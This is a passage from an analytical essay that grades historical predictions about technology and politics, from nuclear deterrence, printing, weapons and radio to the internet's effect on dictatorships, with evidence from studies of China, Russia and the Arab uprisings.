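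Russia and NATO, however, did not fight each other directly after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. NATO countries sent Ukraine many billions of dollars' worth of weapons but kept their own troops out, and President Joe Biden said a direct clash would mean a third world war. Russia did not bomb the depots in Poland that the weapons passed through. Both sides held back much as Brodie would have predicted. He had also warned that an aggressor might use the horror of the bomb to blackmail weak neighbors and take what it wanted, as Hitler had done with the horror of war in the 1930s. The same fear that kept the war from spreading probably made it safer for Russia to start it. Rustad counts eight conflicts between states in 2025, and several had a nuclear power on only one side.

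### Near-accidents

Deterrence depends on governments deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, but several times a faulty machine or a frightened officer nearly caused a launch that no government intended.

- In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of them went through most of the steps needed to explode.
- On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine. They did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.
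- In November 1979 somebody loaded a training program into American warning computers, which then showed a massive Soviet attack.
- In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.
- In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead, and Pakistan did not retaliate.

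It is hard to say how close any of these came to causing a war, because other people would usually have had to make mistakes too. The long record without a nuclear war is weak evidence that the risk has been low. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year since 1953, the world would have had a 48 percent chance of avoiding one until now. By the usual statistical standard, the record rules out only a yearly risk above about 4 percent.

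Even a small risk of nuclear war matters because such a war would kill so many more people. Suppose that without nuclear weapons there would be a great-power war every 50 years that killed 20 million people, or 400,000 a year on average. If nuclear weapons make such wars ten times rarer, but each one kills 500 million, the average rises to a million a year. So the optimists could be right that nuclear weapons make war rarer, and the weapons could still increase the average death toll. In this example, they would save lives only if they made these wars more than 25 times rarer, and nobody knows whether they do.

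### Verdicts on the atomic bomb

| Claim | Did it happen? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Either war or civilization must end (Russell) | Neither has ended | Cannot be judged |
| The bomb will bring about a world government | No | No clear effect |
| International control will remove the danger (Baruch Plan) | Governments never agreed to it | Cannot be judged |
| Fear of retaliation will prevent war between nuclear powers (Brodie) | Mostly, so far | Partly true |

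Russell gave no date, so his claim can still come true. The world has had many wars since 1945 without losing its civilization, but none in which both sides used nuclear weapons. The prediction of a world government failed, and there is little sign that the bomb moved the great powers toward one. Governments had rejected an international air force in the 1930s because nobody wanted to disarm first, and they rejected Baruch's plan for much the same reason.

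Brodie's claim earns the best verdict of any prediction about weapons so far. The most serious direct fighting between nuclear states, on the Chinese–Soviet border in 1969 and between India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025, stopped short of full-scale war. The statistics cannot prove that the bomb is the reason, but it is the most plausible single reason why the United States and the Soviet Union did not fight during the crises over Berlin and Cuba. The reluctance of Russia and NATO to fight each other over Ukraine is also hard to explain without it. The verdict is only "partly true" because the protection has not extended to countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear power's promise to defend them, and a single nuclear war could change it to "the reverse happened".

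## Did print, cheap guns and broadcasting free people from despots?

While Bernard Baruch and Bernard Brodie asked how the atomic bomb would affect relations between states, Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* (October 1945) that such an expensive weapon would strengthen despots against their own people. The opposite hope, that inventions would bring despots down, was already at least 150 years old. Before the internet, people placed that hope mainly in printing, cheap guns and radio.

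### Condorcet on the printing press

Condorcet's *Sketch for an Historical Picture of the Advances of the Human Mind* made the fullest case that printing would free people from despots. Condorcet, a mathematician and politician of the French Revolution, wrote it while hiding from the revolutionary government and died in prison in 1794, a year before it was published. He expected a time when the sun would shine on "free nations only" and tyrants would exist only in history and on the stage.

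Condorcet argued that printing had made it impossible to keep the truth from the public. When books were manuscripts, a ruler could suppress an idea by destroying a few copies. Presses turn out copies so cheaply, and in so many places, that no censor can find them all. Readers who have never met come to share opinions, and this public opinion acts as a court that no ruler controls. He thought truth had the advantage in public opinion because print stirs people less than a speech does but informs them better, and because critics can attack a new error before it takes root. Even strict censorship in most countries would fail, since "a single corner of the earth" with free presses could supply everyone else. And if censors banned every openly dangerous truth, readers could still work out those truths from the harmless-looking ones that were allowed.

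Johannes Gutenberg was printing in Mainz by about 1450, more than three centuries before Condorcet wrote. Condorcet admitted that history shows "few real advances towards liberty" in the period after the invention. He wrote that governments gained order and force, while the people gained only a stronger sense of their rights. Royal power grew in the seventeenth century. The Danish monarchy became absolute in 1660, and the kings of France did not call the Estates General, their national assembly, between 1615 and 1789. Governments also used printing for their own ends. Cardinal Richelieu, the French chief minister, sponsored the country's first weekly newspaper in 1631 and supplied it with articles.

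Censorship also worked better than Condorcet's argument allows. Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021), in *Freedom of the Press?*, recorded which authors the Catholic Church put on its Index of Forbidden Books, and when and where. They found that the bans reduced the printing of those authors' work and slowed the spread of knowledge and the growth of cities. According to the CAGE Research Centre's (2022) summary of this work, creative people also moved to places that resisted the censors. That gives some support to Condorcet's free corner, as does the good trade Dutch printers did in books that France had banned. But smuggled books are expensive and reach few people, and a free press abroad doesn't help when authors are too frightened to write.

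At least one country has had a fairly free press in every year since 1795, so Condorcet's free corner has always existed, yet about three quarters of the world's people live in autocracies. The Soviet Union taught nearly everyone to read and owned all the presses. Its dissidents retyped banned books with carbon paper and passed them around for decades. The censors never fully stopped this, but the readers did not remove the government. Condorcet seems to have assumed that people who knew the truth about their rulers could act on it.

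Representative government spread in the nineteenth century, mostly in countries with many newspapers and readers. National parties and election campaigns are hard to imagine without print. But trade, cities and schooling grew over the same centuries, and political freedom sometimes came before a free press. The English Parliament let the licensing of books lapse in 1695, several years after it deposed one king and limited the powers of the next. Nobody has a good way to tell how much of the later progress was due to printing.

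### Orwell on cheap and costly weapons

Condorcet credited gunpowder as well as printing, because guns ended the superiority of nobles whose armor and trained horses had made them almost invulnerable to common people. Orwell turned this familiar idea into a general rule that despotism tends to prevail when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, but that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers inherently tyrannical, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades inherently democratic.

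Having more people is a bigger advantage when weapons are cheap than when only the side with more money and factories can get enough of them. Suppose a government has £1 million and 10,000 soldiers, and its opponents have £500,000 and 100,000 people willing to fight. If rifles decide battles and cost £5 each, the opponents can arm everyone and outnumber the army ten to one. If tanks decide battles and cost £10,000 each, the government can buy 100, while the opponents can buy at most 50, and only if someone will sell to them.

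Orwell's main evidence was the musket, which he thought had made the American and French revolutions possible. Both revolutions fit his rule only partly. The American rebels imported most of their gunpowder, largely from France, and they won at Yorktown in 1781 because French warships, among the most expensive weapons of the time, had cut off the British army. The French Revolution led within fifteen years to Napoleon's empire. For most of the eighteenth century, the flintlock musket was the standard weapon of absolute monarchs, whose drilled armies used it better than rebels could.

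Cheap weapons have done far more to free countries from foreign rule than to free people from their own rulers. Orwell treated the two as much the same thing. He wrote that rifles let Boers, Moroccans and Abyssinians fight for their independence, "sometimes with success". The best example is Ethiopia, whose army defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896, but the country remained a monarchy until 1974. After 1945 guerrillas with rifles helped to drive the French out of Algeria and the Soviets out of Afghanistan, and neither country became a democracy. In 2021 the Taliban, armed mostly with light weapons, defeated an Afghan army that had American aircraft and armored vehicles, and set up a government without elections.

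Tanks crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 and the protests in Beijing in 1989, as Orwell would have expected. But in April 1974 Portuguese officers drove armored vehicles into Lisbon and overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted more than forty years. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, and their coup collapsed within three days because many of the troops would not act against the crowds. A ruler with expensive weapons does not need the support of most people, but still needs the people who operate the weapons.

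Orwell's forecast about the atomic bomb was half right. He saw that the bomb cost too much for a lone lunatic to build, as rumors had suggested one might. He thought it likely that the few states with the bomb would tacitly agree never to use it on one another and would live in a permanent "cold war", which is roughly what happened. But he was wrong to fear that the bomb would rob subject peoples of "all power to revolt". Britain and France lost nearly all their colonies after 1945, although both became nuclear powers. The white minority government of South Africa built six atomic bombs, dismantled them, and gave up power in 1994. The Soviet Union broke up despite having tens of thousands of warheads. A government can hardly drop an atomic bomb on its own capital, so the weapon protects it much better against foreign armies than against its citizens.

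The number of democracies more than doubled in the last fifty years, while the most powerful weapons were more expensive than ever. That counts against Orwell's rule, though a defender could reply that the rifle remained the dominant weapon in most of the wars people fought. Orwell gave no test for which weapon is dominant, so anyone who picks it after seeing who won can make almost any case fit.

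Near the end of the essay, Orwell reviewed two earlier hopes about technology. People had said that the airplane had "abolished frontiers", but he argued that frontiers became impassable only once it was a serious weapon. People had also expected radio to promote understanding and cooperation between nations, but he wrote that it had become "a means of insulating one nation from another". This is an early attempt to check such predictions, and it is fair but limited. Orwell chose two failures, and he did not ask what frontiers or international relations would have been like without the inventions.

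### Radio in Germany

Between the wars, many people hoped radio would bring peace. Guglielmo Marconi had already said that wireless would make war ridiculous, and in 1927 the BBC adopted the motto "Nation shall speak peace unto nation". In 1936 governments signed a convention at Geneva against broadcasts that stirred up war, but Germany, Italy and Japan did not join. Radio is also easier than print for a government to control. Listeners need only a cheap receiver, but a transmitter is expensive and easy to find, so a government can decide what a whole country hears by seizing a few buildings.

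Germany offers an unusually good test of radio's effect because control of its stations changed hands. Until 1929 the stations mostly avoided politics. From 1929 to January 1933 they supported the governments of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy, and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. After Adolf Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933, the Nazis took over the stations, and Hitler spoke on the radio 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

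Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, estimated radio signal strength in 958 districts from the location and power of the transmitters. They compared changes in the Nazi vote between districts with good and poor reception. They calculated that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 percent of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2 percent. In March 1933 radio helped the Nazis, who would have won 41.0 percent without it instead of 43.9. Before radio carried political news, election results did not vary with signal strength, which suggests that districts with good reception were not simply different to begin with.

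These effects are modest. Radio accounts for only about a quarter of the votes the Nazis gained between November 1932 and March 1933, and in early 1933 they were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking their opponents' meetings. Hitler became chancellor after more than three years in which radio had, on balance, reduced the party's vote, although Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, claimed in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without it. Radio did help them keep power once they had it. Franz von Papen, who was chancellor for part of 1932, had made their takeover of radio easier by putting the regional stations under the Interior Ministry, which ordered them to set aside an hour a day for ministers' speeches.

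Adena and colleagues also found limits to what control of the stations could do. In the later 1930s, exposure to Nazi radio led to more deportations of Jews and more anti-Semitic letters to a Nazi newspaper. But in places with little history of anti-Semitism, which they measured partly by whether a town had attacked its Jews during the Black Death, exposure reduced both. Listeners there may have learned from the propaganda what sort of government they had.

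### Radio in Rwanda

In 1994 extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organized the killing of at least 500,000 people, mostly from the Tutsi minority, in about a hundred days. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), founded by Hutu hardliners the year before, called for the extermination of the Tutsi and became in effect the voice of the new government. Because Rwanda's hills block radio signals more or less at random, *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott 2014) compares villages with better and worse reception of RTLM. Those with better reception later had more people prosecuted for violence in the genocide. The paper estimates that RTLM caused about 51,000 people to take part, or 10 percent of all participants. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect.

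Most of the broadcasts' effect on the militias was indirect. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 6,000 militia members to reception in their own village and 16,000 to reception in neighboring villages, probably because men who had heard the broadcasts recruited in villages nearby.

Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, had earlier questioned the popular view that radio drove the genocide. In a survey of 210 convicted perpetrators, about 85 percent of those who answered the question said radio had not led them to take part. Most said someone had recruited them face to face. Most of the killing also took place in April, before the most violent surviving broadcasts. Straus concluded that radio had a "marginal but real impact", mainly by showing who was in charge and strengthening the hardliners.

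The two findings are closer than they look. If 85 percent said no, 15 percent said yes, which is more than Yanagizawa-Drott's 10 percent. A man recruited by a neighbor who had heard the radio would also count toward the 51,000, but would truthfully tell Straus that radio had not persuaded him. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* adds that an average effect cannot disprove Straus's main argument that the broadcasts mattered only because of the violence around them.

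Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, makes a more serious objection. Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could receive RTLM, not whether they listened. Adena and colleagues could check their signal estimates against radio subscriptions, but Rwanda has no such records. In the median village, the signal reached only a tenth of the area. Danning also tested whether reception helps to predict violence in villages not used to fit the statistical model, and found that it does not. A real effect of 10 percent could be too small for that test to detect. Still, the figure of 51,000 is much less certain than the German results.

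The results in Danning's review of similar research are more mixed. Italians who could hear the BBC more clearly late in the Second World War took part in more resistance. But Croatian villages with better reception of Serbian radio gave more support to extreme Croatian nationalists, nearly the opposite of the understanding between nations that people hoped radio would bring. Many East Germans could watch West German television, but protests were no more common in the areas that received it.

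### Faster news where people already voted

American newspapers of the 1840s are an example of faster news without government control. James Gordon Bennett, editor of the *New York Herald*, predicted that the telegraph would make people more interested in public affairs. Wang (2025) tested this prediction in *The Electric Telegraph, News Coverage, and Political Participation*, using records of when each telegraph line opened. Only big-city dailies could afford telegraphed news, but small papers received the dailies free by mail and copied them. After the telegraph reached St. Louis, the weekly paper in Fayette, Missouri, 120 miles away, printed news from Washington ten days sooner, even though Fayette had no telegraph of its own in these years.

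Wang therefore measured each county's distance from the nearest daily newspaper with a telegraph connection to Washington. When a county came 260 miles closer, its turnout in presidential elections was about 3.2 percentage points higher, compared with an average turnout of about 70 percent. Elections to the House of Representatives showed a similar effect only after Wang left out counties where a major party seemed to be missing from the ballot. Neither party gained at the other's expense. In a sample of 102 small-town weeklies, better access to telegraphed news led to more coverage of Congress, the presidency and the conflict over slavery.

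This is good evidence that faster news helped democracy, but only among people who could already vote. Nearly all voters were white men, and the telegraph did not give the vote to any of the more than three million Americans enslaved in 1850. The telegraph also belonged to private companies, because Congress had declined to buy it, and hundreds of competing newspapers carried its news to the public.

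The effect of these media depended heavily on who controlled them. Germany is the clearest case, because radio there first hurt the Nazis and then helped them, and the main change in between was who ran the stations. So nobody could have forecast radio's effect on German democracy from the technology alone, without also forecasting who would be chancellor.

### Verdicts on print, guns and radio

| Claim | Did it happen? | Verdict |
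|---|---|---|
| Printing makes it impossible to keep truth from the public (Condorcet) | Only in part | Partly true |
| Only free nations will remain (Condorcet) | No | Cannot be judged |
| Cheap weapons give the common people a chance (Orwell) | Sometimes | Partly true |
| Costly weapons bring an age of despotism (Orwell) | No | No clear effect |
| Radio will bring understanding between nations | No | No clear effect |
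| The telegraph will increase interest in public affairs (Bennett) | Yes | Came true |

Condorcet's forecast of a world without tyrants has not come true in more than two centuries, though he set no date. The verdict on print concerns the weaker claim that printing made tyranny rarer. That may well be right, but nobody can observe a modern world without print for comparison. The prediction about cheap weapons is rated "partly true" because they helped several peoples win independence, though many of those peoples then lived under despots of their own. Radio had real effects, some against despotism and some in its favor. Bennett's prediction was the most modest of the six, and it was about a country where voters could already remove their rulers.

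## Did the internet weaken dictators?

A government that wanted to control radio only had to seize a few transmitters. The internet looked much harder to control, because every user could publish as well as read, and a message could take many routes. Between 1989 and 2000, a former president, an activist and a sitting president each predicted that digital technology would defeat censorship or the governments that relied on it.

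### What Reagan, Barlow and Clinton said

"The Goliath of totalitarianism will be brought down by the David of the microchip," Ronald Reagan said in his London lecture of June 13, 1989. He set no date for this, but he reasoned that technology would make it ever harder for a state to control what its people knew. According to Learning on Screen, he thought the communications revolution had already started an irrepressible march toward democracy in the communist countries. *Ronald Reagan on democracy for China* (1989), a recording from the same lecture, contains a plea for the Chinese democracy movement. Nine days before the lecture, the Chinese army had killed hundreds of people in Beijing, perhaps many more.

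John Perry Barlow helped found the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, Barlow (1996) told the world's governments that "you have no sovereignty where we gather" and no "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". He was mainly angry with his own government. In the email introducing the declaration, *A Cyberspace Independence Declaration* (1996), he complained that a new American law would punish swearing online with a $250,000 fine. But in the declaration he also named China, Russia and Singapore among the countries putting up "guard posts" on the internet, and predicted that these would not work for long.

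Near the end, Barlow conceded that people online would "continue to consent to your rule over our bodies". This was a large concession, because a government with that power can arrest people for what they post. Online speech in the United States was free largely because the Supreme Court protected it, striking down the American law's ban on indecency in 1997.

Clinton (2000), in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, predicted that "in the new century, liberty will spread by cell phone and cable modem." He wanted Congress to grant China permanent normal trade relations as it joined the World Trade Organization. Membership would end Chinese tariffs on information technology by 2005, and the number of internet addresses in China had already grown from 2 million to 9 million in a year. He compared China's crackdown on the internet to "trying to nail Jell-O to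 the wall".

People who quote the Jell-O line usually leave out Clinton's hedges. He said that joining the WTO would not create a free society in China "overnight" and that it "doesn't guarantee" political reform. He said change would take pressure inside China and support from abroad. He made only the weaker claim that China would move "faster and further in the right direction" than if Congress turned it away. He also gave a reason unrelated to the internet. As people left state firms, the government would stop being their employer and landlord and would have fewer ways to control them.

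But Clinton also said that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand", and he took China's attempts at censorship as proof that the internet threatened the established order. That argument is hard to disprove, since an uncensored Chinese internet would have seemed to support it too. One supporter he quoted, Martin Lee, the leader of Hong Kong's Democratic Party, called the trade agreement the best long-term hope for China. In 2021 a Hong Kong court gave Lee a suspended prison sentence for taking part in an unauthorized march.

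### How a network could hurt a dictator

The simplest way the internet can weaken a dictator is by spreading facts. People who can read uncensored news learn about corruption and failures that their government hides, and they support the government less. The internet also makes it easy for people to coordinate. A protest needs a time and a place, and organizers can send these to thousands of people at once without an office or a printing press.

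The third way is through common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something and also knows that everyone else knows it. Suppose 10,000 people in a town want their ruler gone. Each would join a march of at least 2,000, because the police could not arrest so many, but each believes that only 500 others feel the same way, so nobody marches. Now suppose every household secretly receives a letter saying that all 10,000 agree. The letters help less than they could, because no reader can tell whether the neighbors got one or believed it. If all 10,000 instead sign a public page where they can see one another's names, each can expect the others to come.

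The economist Timur Kuran used a similar idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everybody. People who had hidden their opinions for years discovered within weeks how many others had been hiding the same ones.

These mechanisms should have different effects. Spreading facts should lower support for the government even if nobody protests. Easier coordination should increase turnout at protests even if opinions stay the same. Common knowledge should have little effect until enough people are connected, and then a large one.

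### 1989 to 1991

By the end of 1991 the communist governments of Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union had fallen, which seemed to prove Reagan right. Broadcasts mattered on some of the decisive days. On November 9, 1989, an East German official, Günter Schabowski, mistakenly told a televised press conference that new travel rules applied immediately. West German television reported that the border was open, East Berliners went to see for themselves, and the guards gave way. Six weeks later, Romanian state television was showing a speech by the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu live when part of the crowd began to jeer. The broadcast broke off for a few minutes, but viewers across the country had already seen the jeering and knew that others had too, so opposition to him had become common knowledge. He fled the next day.

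But the medium was television, which governments had lived with for decades, and few people in the Soviet bloc had ever used a computer network. The most important change was probably political. The Soviet Union had sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and Mikhail Gorbachev made clear he would not do the same. The communist economies were also doing badly.

The most useful comparison is China, where the students in Beijing had fax machines and the attention of the world's television crews. The government still crushed their movement, because it was willing to shoot and the army obeyed. Communications technology may have sped up the European revolutions, but there is little reason to think it caused them.

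### The Arab uprisings

Mohamed Bouazizi, a Tunisian street vendor, set himself on fire on December 17, 2010, after officials confiscated his goods. Videos of the protests that followed spread on Facebook, and the satellite channel Al Jazeera showed them to a far larger audience. President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali fled on January 14. In Egypt, a Facebook page in memory of Khaled Said, a young man whom police had beaten to death, called for protests on January 25. President Hosni Mubarak resigned on February 11. By early 2012 the rulers of Libya and Yemen had also lost power.

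The best evidence on Egypt comes from Zeynep Tufekci and Christopher Wilson's survey of about a thousand people who took part in the protests in Cairo's Tahrir Square. Nearly half had first heard of the protests face to face, and a little over a quarter through Facebook. Those who used social media were more likely to have come on the first day, which matters because a protest that fails on its first day may not continue. But people who use Facebook for politics may be keener to protest anyway.

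Comparing countries makes the internet look less important. In 2010, only about one person in seven was online in Libya and Yemen, and both had revolutions. More than two thirds were online in the United Arab Emirates, where there was hardly any protest. The Emirates were also much richer, so this comparison can't rule out an effect, but it does show that widespread internet use was neither necessary nor sufficient for an uprising.

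Egypt's government cut off almost the entire internet for five days from the night of January 27. The protests the next day were the biggest so far. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued that the blackout helped spread them, because people who could no longer follow events from home went outside to find out what was happening, and gathered in many places instead of one. But Mubarak's government may have cut the connection because it already expected a huge protest that day.

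The internet may have helped to remove the rulers of Egypt, Libya, Yemen and Tunisia, but none of those countries is a democracy now. Egypt elected a president in 2012, and the army removed him a year later. Libya and Yemen fell into civil war. Tunisia was a democracy for most of a decade, until President Kais Saied suspended parliament in 2021 and began to rule by decree. In Bahrain the monarchy put down the protests with the help of Saudi troops. Bashar al-Assad of Syria stayed in power through more than thirteen years of war, until armed rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

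### Morozov and Diamond

In *The Net Delusion*, Evgeny Morozov, a writer from Belarus, argued that Western governments had fallen for "cyber-utopianism", the belief that the internet favors the oppressed. Secret police who had once needed informers or torture to learn who an activist's friends were could now look at Facebook. Governments could also pay bloggers to spread propaganda. The book came out in January 2011, the month Ben Ali fled, and the timing made Morozov look foolish for a year or two and then rather far-sighted.

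He thought most people would use an open internet for fun anyway. He drew on research by Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller, who found that East Germans with access to West German television were, if anything, more satisfied with communist rule, apparently because the programs entertained them.

Morozov's main example was Iran's "Twitter revolution" of 2009, when huge crowds protested against a disputed election. Iran had fewer than 20,000 registered Twitter accounts at the time, and much of the excitement on the site came from abroad. The US State Department asked Twitter to postpone maintenance so that Iranians could keep posting. Morozov thought the request gave every autocrat reason to treat American websites as tools of American policy.

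Larry Diamond, a political scientist at Stanford, had taken a more hopeful view in his 2010 article "Liberation Technology". He pointed to sites such as Malaysiakini, which reported what Malaysia's government-friendly newspapers left out. But he also discussed China's censorship at length and wrote that people, organizations and governments would decide who won. By 2019 he was warning of "postmodern totalitarianism".

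The two men agreed more than the debate at the time suggested, since both thought the technology could serve either side. They disagreed about which side would usually make better use of it, which is an empirical question.

### How China nailed up the Jell-O

China has more than 1.1 billion internet users, over a hundred times the 9 million addresses that impressed Clinton, and the Communist Party still rules without competition. The Party uses several layers of internet controls.

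The outermost layer of China's censorship is the Great Firewall. Traffic between China and the rest of the world passes through a small number of gateways, where equipment inspects it. If someone requests a forbidden site, the system can supply a false address or forge a message that makes both computers close the connection. It also slows down much foreign traffic. Users can get around most of this with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts their traffic and sends it through a server abroad. But VPNs are a nuisance to find and keep working, and Chinese sites load quickly. Margaret Roberts, in her 2018 book *Censored*, calls this kind of inconvenience friction, and argues that it works well because most people hardly notice it.

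Inside the country, the law holds internet companies responsible for what their users post. A company that lets too much through can lose its license, so it hires its own censors and tends to delete too much rather than too little. Private companies therefore do much of the state's censorship and pay for it themselves. Users also have to register with a phone number tied to their identity.

In 2011, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese sites before censors could remove them, then checked which ones disappeared. The censors deleted about 13 percent. Posts that harshly criticized the government were no more likely to be deleted than others. Instead, the censors targeted posts about events that had brought crowds into the streets, or might do so, even when the posts supported the government. The researchers later opened accounts on 100 sites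 and submitted randomly assigned posts of their own, with much the same result. This suggests the censors cared less about suppressing facts than about preventing coordination and common knowledge.

In a 2017 study, the same researchers estimated that the government also fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year, mostly cheerful remarks that change the subject.

Letting people complain is also useful to a dictator, who normally has trouble learning what people think because they are afraid to say. Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu studied 13 billion posts on Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, and found that the posts could help predict protests a day ahead and corruption charges against officials a year ahead. However, the 2011 findings date from before Xi Jinping took power, and criticism alone has become considerably more dangerous since.

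The censorship system can fail for a few days. In November 2022, after a deadly fire in an apartment building in Urumqi, people in many Chinese cities protested against the covid lockdowns. Many held up blank sheets of paper, which people understood even though there were no words to censor. Videos spread faster than censors could delete them. The police then searched phones for VPNs and foreign apps. Within two weeks, the government dropped most of its covid rules. The protests probably hastened that change, but they did not visibly weaken the party's hold on power.

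### What Beijing students did with an open internet

Clinton's argument assumes that people want what the censors hide. Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this in an experiment published in 2019. They recruited about 1,800 students at two elite universities in Beijing, gave a randomly chosen group free access to the uncensored internet, and followed them for 18 months.

Nearly half of the students who were offered the access never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news sites. Chen and Yang then encouraged some of the students with four months of quizzes that paid small rewards for knowing what was in the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. These students went on reading foreign news after the rewards stopped. They learned more about events that China censors, trusted their government less, and became more pessimistic about the economy. They also said they were more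 willing to act, for instance by planning to leave the country. A few passed on what they had learned to their roommates.

The facts did change the students' minds, as the optimists had predicted, once the students were paid to look at them. Chen and Yang calculated that, with so little demand and sharing, China's censorship could survive even if many people got open access. They studied elite students, who have a lot to gain from the existing system and a lot to lose by discussing politics. Other Chinese people might respond differently, though it isn't obvious in which direction.

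### Do networks bring people into the streets?

Places with internet access differ from places without it in wealth, age and education, so simply comparing their protests proves little about the internet's effect. The better studies use something that affected who got connected but had no other link to politics.

*Liberation Technology* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2020) used maps of phone signal and protests across Africa from 1998 to 2012 and found that mobile phones increased mass protest, but only during economic downturns. To isolate the effect of phones, it used differences in lightning, since frequent strikes damage equipment and delay mobile coverage. People with phones reacted more strongly both to bad economic news and to other people's decisions to protest. The phones could do little more than call and text, which suggests that coordination does not need much bandwidth.

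Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, used an even odder source of chance variation in social media use. Pavel Durov launched VKontakte (VK), which became Russia's biggest social network, in 2006 after graduating from Saint Petersburg State University, and personally approved the first accounts. Most went to fellow students, whose friends and relatives back home then joined. Cities that happened to have sent more students to the university in Durov's years therefore had more VK users in 2011, while cities that had sent more students a few years earlier or later did not.

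In December 2011 Russians protested against fraud in a parliamentary election. On the first weekend, 133 of the 625 cities studied in *Social Media and Protest Participation* had a demonstration. Where the social network VK had 10 percent more users, the chance of a protest was 4.6 percentage points higher and 19 percent more people took part. Later VK use did not predict which cities had protests before VK existed, going back to the 1980s, which makes it less likely that VK was simply more popular in rebellious cities. *Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"* (2023) corrects a mistake the researchers found in two of their control variables. According to their 2023 summary, the results hold.

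The study also provides evidence that VK increased protest by helping people coordinate. Cities with more VK users gave the governing party more votes, and their residents were less likely to say, a few weeks before the election, that they would protest, so VK did not work by turning people against the government. Its effect on protest was larger in big cities, where strangers have more trouble coordinating, and appeared only once enough people had joined. The effect was weaker in large cities where users were split between VK and Facebook, although news of the fraud was widespread on both. The same network therefore raised support for Vladimir Putin's government and made it easier for a minority to march against it.

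Nils Weidmann and Espen Geelmuyden Rød studied cities in more than 60 autocracies for their 2019 book *The Internet and Political Protest in Autocracies*. They measured internet use from traffic data rather than government figures. Protests were generally less likely to start in better-connected cities, presumably because the authorities used the network to spot trouble early. But protests that did start there were more likely to continue and to spread to other cities.

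An invented example shows how these two effects can cancel out. Suppose 20 protests start in a decade in an autocracy without the internet, and one in ten grows into a national crisis. In an autocracy with the internet, only eight start, but one in four grows into a crisis. Both governments face two crises, though the one with the internet has quieter years in between. An observer who looked only at the crises would think the internet was bringing dictators down.

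Larger protests also don't succeed as often as they used to. Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, found that about 65 percent of nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34 percent did in the 2010s, when such campaigns were more common than ever. Governments have learned how to handle them. Tufekci adds that a movement that fills a square in a week through social media often can't negotiate or change tactics the way a movement that had to spend a year building an organization could. Russia's protests fit this description, and they faded after Putin won back the presidency in March 2012.

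### Do people trust their government less?

*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) is the largest study of opinion. 3G was the first type of mobile network on which people could comfortably browse the web and watch videos. The study combined data on 3G coverage in 2,232 regions of 116 countries with surveys of 840,537 people from 2008 to 2017, and compared regions of the same country as coverage arrived. In an average region, 39 percent of the population gained access over the decade, which lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent. A separate test using lightning strikes produced the same result. Confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet, did not change.

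The effect varied in ways that fit the argument about facts. It was stronger where governments controlled newspapers and television, and the least corrupt governments, such as Denmark's, gained approval. Real corruption scandals damaged a government's reputation more in regions with 3G. But where governments censored the internet, 3G had no effect on approval, even though just as many people went online. Most of the dictators Reagan and Clinton had in mind censor the internet.

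Elected governments, by contrast, were much more vulnerable to disappointed voters because they had to count their votes. In 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies, the arrival of 3G reduced governing parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points in an average region. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Guriev and colleagues could not say why. According to a study they also cite, fast internet helped end a ruling coalition's 40-year monopoly on power in Malaysia, where the government dominated the press but held elections that the opposition could contest.

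These findings seem to contradict the Russian study, in which VK raised support for the government. The most likely explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Most of what Russians read on VK in those years was not hostile to the government, whereas 3G gave people access to the whole internet, including videos about official corruption.

### Switching it off

Governments that did not build a censorship system like China's early on can still shut off the internet. Schneier's *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025) calls Egypt's 2011 shutdown the first notable example. Access Now, a digital rights group that has counted shutdowns since 2016, recorded 313 in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023 (*When repression meets resistance*, 2026). Myanmar had 95 and India 65. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 125. These figures include blocks on single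 apps as well as full blackouts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Internet Freedom Under Threat* notes that the count leaves out some countries with permanent controls, such as China and North Korea.

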